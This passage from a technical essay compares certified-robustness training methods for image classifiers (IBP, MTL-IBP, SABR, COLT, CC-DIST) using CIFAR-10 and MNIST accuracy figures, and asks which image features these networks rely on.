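Part of this argument holds at a perturbation radius of 2/255. The MTL-IBP network is provably robust on 64.41% of CIFAR-10 test images, while the IBP network withstands attacks on at most 56.10%. So on at least 8% of the images, the MTL-IBP network is provably correct under every allowed perturbation and the IBP network can be fooled. A stronger attack could not overturn this comparison. The MTL-IBP network must make better use of predictive features that survive changes of two brightness steps.

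Those features need not be meaningful, since a robust background, such as the water behind a ship, also survives such changes. Plain IBP training may have removed some robust background features along with parts of the object, and a gentler method could restore both. The mixtures would then be more accurate and rely more on the background. This would fit the claim in Banerjee and colleagues' abstract that combined training tends towards "the middle ground".

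At 8/255, by contrast, the MTL-IBP network has 5.8 points more clean accuracy than the IBP network but only 0.5 points more accuracy under attack. Almost all of the net gain therefore comes from images that the network classifies correctly only when they are not attacked. The features behind this gain are fragile at this radius. They could include visible details such as fur texture, which a change of eight brightness steps can disturb, or patterns that no person would notice. Clean accuracy doesn't distinguish between the two.

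The maps also don't match the accuracies. On MNIST, Müller and colleagues list SABR at 99.23% clean and 98.22% certified accuracy for radius 0.1, and COLT at 99.2% and 97.1%. At radius 0.3, SABR is well ahead on both, with 98.75% and 93.40% against COLT's 97.3% and 85.7%. Yet Banerjee and colleagues found that COLT's maps followed the digit and SABR's didn't. Either the more accurate method has less understandable features, or the maps are wrong and the main evidence for combined training is gone.

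An experiment by Melis and colleagues shows that two networks can agree on clean images but work differently. They trained students on CIFAR-10 to match a robust teacher's probabilities on clean images only, with no attacks or bounds. At 2/255, the student classified 89.89% of the clean images correctly, slightly more than its teacher, but its accuracy under attack was 30.72%, compared with the teacher's 72.41%. At 8/255, the student's accuracy under attack was 0.52% and the teacher's was 42.48%. The students had learned to give the teacher's answers using much more fragile features. When students instead had to match the teacher's probabilities on attacked images, they kept nearly all of its robustness. Matching a teacher on attacked images therefore passes on more than matching it on clean ones, but it still doesn't guarantee that the student relies on the same parts of the image.

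No published study appears to have examined which features TAPS, MTL-IBP, CC-DIST or AD-CERT networks rely on, so the question that the COLT maps raised remains open for the best certified networks of the last three years. CTBENCH comes closest, with tests that measure accuracy on corrupted images, where the whole picture is changed.

CC-DIST would be an especially informative case because it trains the student to copy the teacher's last hidden layer, which is the layer ProFIt analyses. If the student matches the teacher closely on clean and attacked images, the same neuron should respond to much the same thing in both networks, and ProFIt could compare a certified network with an adversarially trained one neuron by neuron. Proving robustness for the teachers would be difficult, since Mao and colleagues could not do so for any of the ten test images they tried on a PGD-trained network at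 2/255. The comparison would have to use a smaller radius, or gradient maps of the shared neurons, which don't require a proof.
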